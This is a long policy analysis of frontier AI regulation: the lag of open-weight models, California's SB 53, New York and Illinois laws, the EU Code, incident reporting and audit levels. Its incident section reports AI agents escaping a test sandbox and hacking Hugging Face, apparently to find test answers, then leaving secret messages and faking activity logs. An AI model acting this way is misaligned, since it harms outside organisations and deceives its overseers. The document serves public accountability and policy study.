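A threshold based on data might work better. Gupta and colleagues argue that danger comes from the combination of a model, its data and the purpose someone uses it for, so regulators should look at data as well as size. For example, a law could require safeguards for any model trained on detailed data about viruses that are dangerous to humans, however little compute it used. But vaccine researchers need the same data. The approach would also be hard to extend to cyberattacks, because models get much of their hacking skill from ordinary computer code.

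### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

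The lag between open and closed models depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the lag over every day in a period. It found an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its previous analysis. For this average, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

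Both methods may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. The leading companies also don't release some of their best models.

General scores are a poor guide to particular dangers. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure at its release. But it scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of cyberattack skill, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

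Tests of cyber skills therefore give more useful figures for regulators:

- In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.
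- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters.

Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, because they improve as fast as the ones they follow. They are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older closed models that performed similarly.

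### What the lag means for frontier laws

Some open models fall below every legal compute threshold but have nearly the same abilities as models above all of them. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 scores 147 on a general index of abilities, and its training compute is roughly estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, an open model released less than seven months later, scores 148 but used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about one eighty-sixth as much and below even the EU's threshold. The newest open models may well have used more compute, and distillation may explain part of the difference.

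The EU could still designate a model like Kimi K2.5 as having systemic risk, which would remove the partial exemption from the AI Act that open-weight models get. Enforcing the Act would be harder than designating the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app soon after it launched in January 2025, but people could still download the model. The Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative has no control over copies of the model.

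CEPS would therefore impose duties on the websites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This could stop many casual users, and rules are easier to enforce against a website that operates in Europe than against a developer in China. It would do less to stop determined criminals, who can get the files through mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks.

Weak safeguards make the problem worse. Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model significantly increases what malicious attackers can do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also found that refusals by earlier Chinese open models hardly got in the way of its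 tests.

Restricting open models would also have drawbacks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study how such models work internally. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

### Will small developers catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep increasing their spending much faster than everyone else. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. In both cases, the model's error at predicting the next token is

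L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the compute. The 1.7 is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. As C grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, so each further increase in compute helps less.

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both developers. Together they give the meek developer 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9 times as much effective compute each year for the same money. The leader also spends about 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP, the difference in error after t years is

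0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

| Years | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. Small developers would catch up even sooner if they only wanted to *run* a good model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a developer can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year.

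Some researchers conclude that governments have a "governance window" in which only a few large organisations have the most powerful models and rules can be narrowly targeted. After that, limits on training compute may not stop dangerous abilities from becoming common. The researchers also warn that a few companies could gain a great deal of power during the window.

The argument depends on three assumptions:

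- **The goal stays the same.** Both models learn to predict the same body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that are not in that text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds there.
- **Everyone gets the better algorithms.** If the leaders keep their best methods secret, the meek developer's compute grows more slowly.
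- **Small differences in error don't matter much.** In a contest they might. A slightly better attacker could win most of the time against a slightly worse defender, just as a slightly faster runner wins most races.

Their evidence is also mixed. The gap between the best models and those at a fixed low price narrowed quickly. But when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

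Progress at the frontier has not slowed as this model would suggest. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues were unsure about, probably explains much of this. Prediction error, which their formula describes directly, has also fallen much faster at OpenAI since early 2026 than in the years before. Better methods could explain that without contradicting the formula, but smaller developers would benefit only if they learned those methods too.

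The lag of open models gives a less clear answer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task an open model can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models currently manage tasks about 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 doublings. If both rates continued, open models would draw level after

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

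It would be unwise to count on this, because Epoch AI's broader index showed the average lag growing slightly up to May. Moonshot and Amazon also aren't "meek" developers, since both spend vastly more than $1,000. Models that people can run at home are a closer test. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

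Whether small developers fully catch up with the frontier matters less for safety than for competition. A model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so after a much better model appears, unless the hospital has improved its defences in the meantime.

### Bottlenecks and time to prepare

Someone who designs a virus or a toxin on a computer still has to make it, which often means ordering DNA from a company. The company can screen the order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. It can do this whether the design came from a frontier model, a specialised tool or a textbook, so screening is a good way to address the gaps in frontier law. Anderljung and colleagues support it, as do their critics Narayanan and Kapoor.

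But biological design tools can make screening harder, because they can propose a sequence that looks unfamiliar and might still do the same thing as a known dangerous one. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught nearly all the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team ran the test entirely on computers, so, as with the toxic molecules, it did not show how many designs would be harmful in reality. Screening also fails if a customer can order from a company that doesn't screen.

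Cyberattacks have no comparable physical bottleneck, so defenders depend more on having time to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 let selected organisations find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before similarly capable open models arrived. They count GLM-5.3, released in August, as one such model. In June, CEPS's pessimistic scenario had been that an open equivalent of Mythos would appear within 18 months.

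A published security fix can show an attacker where the flaw was, so finding flaws is not enough to protect users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Software companies could reduce this danger without a new AI law by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them.

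Early access also has to reach the organisations that need it. CEPS notes that the first defenders to receive Mythos included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access. A delay of weeks uses up a substantial part of the four-to-seven-month lag.

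## What must frontier developers publish and report?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety policy, and the state can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. New York and Illinois have copied this approach. The EU's regulator gets more information, and EU rules specify more of what a policy must contain.

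### The safety framework

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

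- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capability thresholds the developer uses, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The law leaves the answers to the developer, so a company could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

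The developer must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, including to weaken it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

### The report with each new model

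A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. For smaller developers, the report contains only basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, which most of them already published voluntarily.

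A developer must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available for others to use. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use, but large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

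- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

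If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the parameters of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators narrowed the definition this way late in the bill's passage.

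The public can also report incidents, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This could help when a customer or victim notices a problem before the developer does.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, first has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

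These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises how few people remain eligible.

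A large developer that fails to follow its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue. Because the penalty applies only to large developers, a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would break the law by hiding an incident but would not risk this fine.

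For a large company, $1 million is not much. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its frameworks and model reports are the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes several differences:

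- **Incidents:** A developer has 72 hours to report. The clock starts once it knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for a long internal investigation to finish.
- **Registration:** A large developer must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more.
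- **Penalties:** The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **New rules:** The office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office will publish a list of registered developers. It can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to register. New York has no counterpart to California's special whistleblower chapter.

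Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. It also gives little detail on how to assess and reduce risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds this detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other way.

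The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The signatory divides each danger into tiers, decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office. When it puts a model on the market, it also sends the office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

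A signatory has to publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European officials see much more than the public does. In California, officials and the public mostly read the same framework and model report.

The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
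|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

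### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a Californian developer with $20 billion in revenue sells a frontier model in New York and the EU, and has signed the Code. A software firm has built the model into an agent that manages computer networks. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, the developer learns that the agent has broken into the network of a hospital in Dublin. Neither California's nor New York's definition of an incident depends on where the harm occurs.

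The deadlines depend on what happened:

| What happened | California | New York | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted against its instructions and copied patient records. Nobody was hurt. | No report | No report | 6 March |
| The agent acted against its instructions and shut down equipment. A patient died. | 16 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 6 March |
| A criminal told the agent to shut down the equipment. A patient died. | Probably no report | Probably no report | 6 March |

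The EU deadline would move to 3 March if the disruption to the hospital was serious and irreversible. If other patients were still in danger, both states would also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 2 March. In every case the model's developer must report, not the software firm, so the reports can cover only what the developer finds out.

The last row shows a large gap in the state laws. When a criminal uses a model to kill someone, the developer has not lost control of it in any ordinary sense, and one death is far below the 50 needed for a catastrophe. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so a lawyer might argue that the criminal's success counts as one. But a developer that preferred not to report would also have a good argument that it does not.

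The public would learn little from any of these reports, and the patient's family might never learn which model was involved. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, although officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. California and New York will publish annual summaries that combine incidents and leave out names, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. The AI Office must protect confidential information and doesn't have to publish incident reports.

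### Incident reporting in the first year

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the most important AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own testing, and then made its role public.

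Mission Local reports that a state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the definition did not apply. It is less clear whether the category for deception did. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, so the wording of the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reports that it does. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, a standard that the law does not explain.

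It is also uncertain whether the EU rules would have required a report. A cyberattack on another company fits the Code's five-day reporting category, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models involved was a pre-release version.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier attack on a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The public learned of them through voluntary company disclosures and news reports, so the number of other incidents is unknown.

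California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quickly announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had not supported until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing if their conduct could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This change would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to be hurt.

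In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, ways to expand incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A definition that included every failed test or minor security breach could make the serious cases harder to spot. OpenAI's wording avoids much of this problem by focusing on outside victims. But it would miss an agent that escaped and was caught before reaching anyone else's systems, and regulators should want that kind of warning.

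### Have developers followed their frameworks?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident it has complied.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it had no definitive test for that ability.

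The later allegations concern the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to satisfy the law. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI promised in the framework to assign every new model a tier from one to three in each of the Code's four categories of danger. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It instead assessed both under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

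The watchdog has a reasonable case on this point, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the results of the assessments in its framework. OpenAI did publish tests related to the danger, such as whether Astra could evade the company's monitors. But those tests don't show which tier OpenAI thinks the model belongs in, or whether it has taken the precautions for that tier.

Google has faced complaints similar to those against OpenAI. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, says Google updated its Deep Think system in February. The system's score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation after a material increase in performance, but it first pointed to its evaluation of the older model. It later said it had done additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with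 its own report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Developers still don't know how closely they have to follow the wording of their own safety frameworks, and a court ruling on any of these disputes would help.

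### Does disclosure produce useful evidence?

SB 53 is based on the principle of "trust but verify", which Bommasani and colleagues proposed in their 2025 report for California. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to applying the principle. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi, Singer and colleagues argue that the law eases the evidence dilemma. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence behind them. Governments can check the claims and write better rules later.

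*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings makes a similar case.

The disputes over OpenAI's models offer some support for this view. Outsiders could spot the missing tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework that promised them. The law also makes such a promise harder to ignore. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the rule did not apply to a coding model. A large developer that did this in California today could face a penalty.

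The record on incidents is much worse, since the law has not yet produced any public evidence about them. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They call SB 53 a first step. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One author now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

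Gallagher's main objection is that SB 53 holds companies to standards they write themselves. The law penalises a developer for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher finds that this document sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and that it is much less detailed than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which California cannot enforce.

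Binding promises can also distort a company's judgement about its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in, but a legal penalty for breaking the policy would increase the pressure.

Dean Ball has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write them, but points out that companies are not the only alternative. American accounting standards, for example, come from an independent board of experts supervised by a federal regulator, not from the companies that must follow them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government would set the goals and license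 competing private bodies to work out how developers should meet them.

The EU's Code is partway between California's approach and this one. Outside experts decided which four dangers every signatory must assess, and the AI Office can question a developer's reasoning. But the developer still defines its own tiers and chooses how much risk to accept, so the Code only partly addresses the objection.

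Independent auditors would not answer it either unless the standards improved. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow.

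## Who tests and audits the models, and how much can they see?

The public cannot rely on a developer's safety claims until someone outside the company has checked them, and Ziosi and colleagues want governments to do more of this checking. Government institutes in the United States and Britain already test models under voluntary agreements with developers. A few private organisations examine models too, usually with less access. No American state will require an independent audit of a frontier developer until 2028, when Illinois's requirement takes effect.

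### How a government evaluates a model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, starts by agreeing on terms with a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with it in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

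The developer then gives the office access to a model, often before release. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to discuss viruses, testers learn little about what information it could give a criminal who might later find a way around the refusals.

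The evaluators look for abilities and risks that matter to national security. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that they can work in classified environments, which presumably lets them ask questions about weapons that they could not show to the company. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a government taskforce. The agreements let the developer decide whether to improve the model in response.

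Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and it publishes more. It has published results on Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on a simulated company network, how well models help with laboratory work, and how easily testers get past models' safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by CAISI and the British institute has found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is good evidence that voluntary testing can make models safer.

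CAISI's recent work is hard to judge. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The office is also short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super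 intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. More money would help, but the public would gain much less if the test results stayed secret. By contrast, the government shares data from its car crash tests with buyers.

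### Why an audit is more than a test

A test measures what a model can do. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, also establishes whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards, which requires non-public information. Besides running tests, the auditor might read the records of a decision to release a model, interview the people who made that decision, and confirm that customers are using the same model that the testers evaluated.

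A test result can be correct and still give a false impression of the company, for several reasons:

- The company has other models. Its main product may be well protected while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
- The product changes after the test. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can make the same model more dangerous.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out as part of an agent that takes many small steps.
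- The weakest point may be somewhere else. A thief who steals a model's parameters can run it without any of the protections on the public service.

Testing only OpenAI's public products would have missed the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents in an internal test.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If a company cannot account for how it used its chips, it may have trained an undisclosed model. Interviews may reveal that staff routinely take shortcuts that the written policy forbids.

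The proposed audits would also cover more kinds of harm than the state frontier laws, including emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. The California and New York laws leave out both, and the EU's Code of Practice covers them only in part.

Most outside evaluation fell far short of this at the end of 2025. Evaluators typically had the same access as ordinary users, tested a model once, and worked under confidential contracts. Some developers mentioned outside testers without naming them. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was one of the first assessments thorough enough to count as even a basic audit. METR has since assessed how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

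### Four levels of assurance

Independent scrutiny can mean a three-week test or a three-year inspection, which justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor checked.

The levels depend partly on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. Grey-box access is between the two.

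| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says |
| 2: moderate | Several months | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
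| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant process or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

If a company says it has no model more dangerous than the one it sells, a level 1 auditor would largely have to believe it. At level 2, computing records and interviews might expose a model the company had carelessly left out, but probably not one it was determined to hide. At level 3, continuous records of computing use should reveal any large secret training run. A level 4 audit should catch even fairly small ones, because several teams would inspect the hardware independently and employees could earn a reward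 for reporting unexplained computing.

The reliance on samples at level 2 is a bigger weakness than it may seem. Imagine that a company granted 200 exceptions to its safety rules last year, four of them improperly, and the auditor examines 20 at random. The chance of missing all four is

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 ≈ 65%.

The auditor would probably notice if the company broke its rules all the time. But a single bad decision about a dangerous model could matter more than many minor lapses, so it makes sense to examine the most important decisions individually and sample the rest.

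The wording of an auditor's conclusion should depend on the level of the audit. After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would still be true if the auditor had not looked hard enough. After a level 2 audit, the auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules.

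Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies, such as those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with large investments. Level 4 could eventually help the United States and China verify an AI safety agreement, since each would expect the other to try to cheat.

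They guess that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. For a company just above the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least at the lower levels.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers. These suit things that change slowly, such as a company's security and decision-making, but they are much too infrequent for the models themselves. An audit of Anthropic that finished in January 2026 would have missed both Mythos Preview, announced in April, and Mythos 5, which followed in June. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between.

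The usefulness of the Illinois audits will also depend on how much access auditors get. With only level 1 access, they will learn little about a company beyond the model they examine.

A federal agreement may bring in auditors sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the accord.

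*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for hacking or other unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

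The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
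| Adopt basic in-house standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee to check on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the accord's December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, and there is no deadline for the audit itself. The accord has no penalty for missing any of its deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

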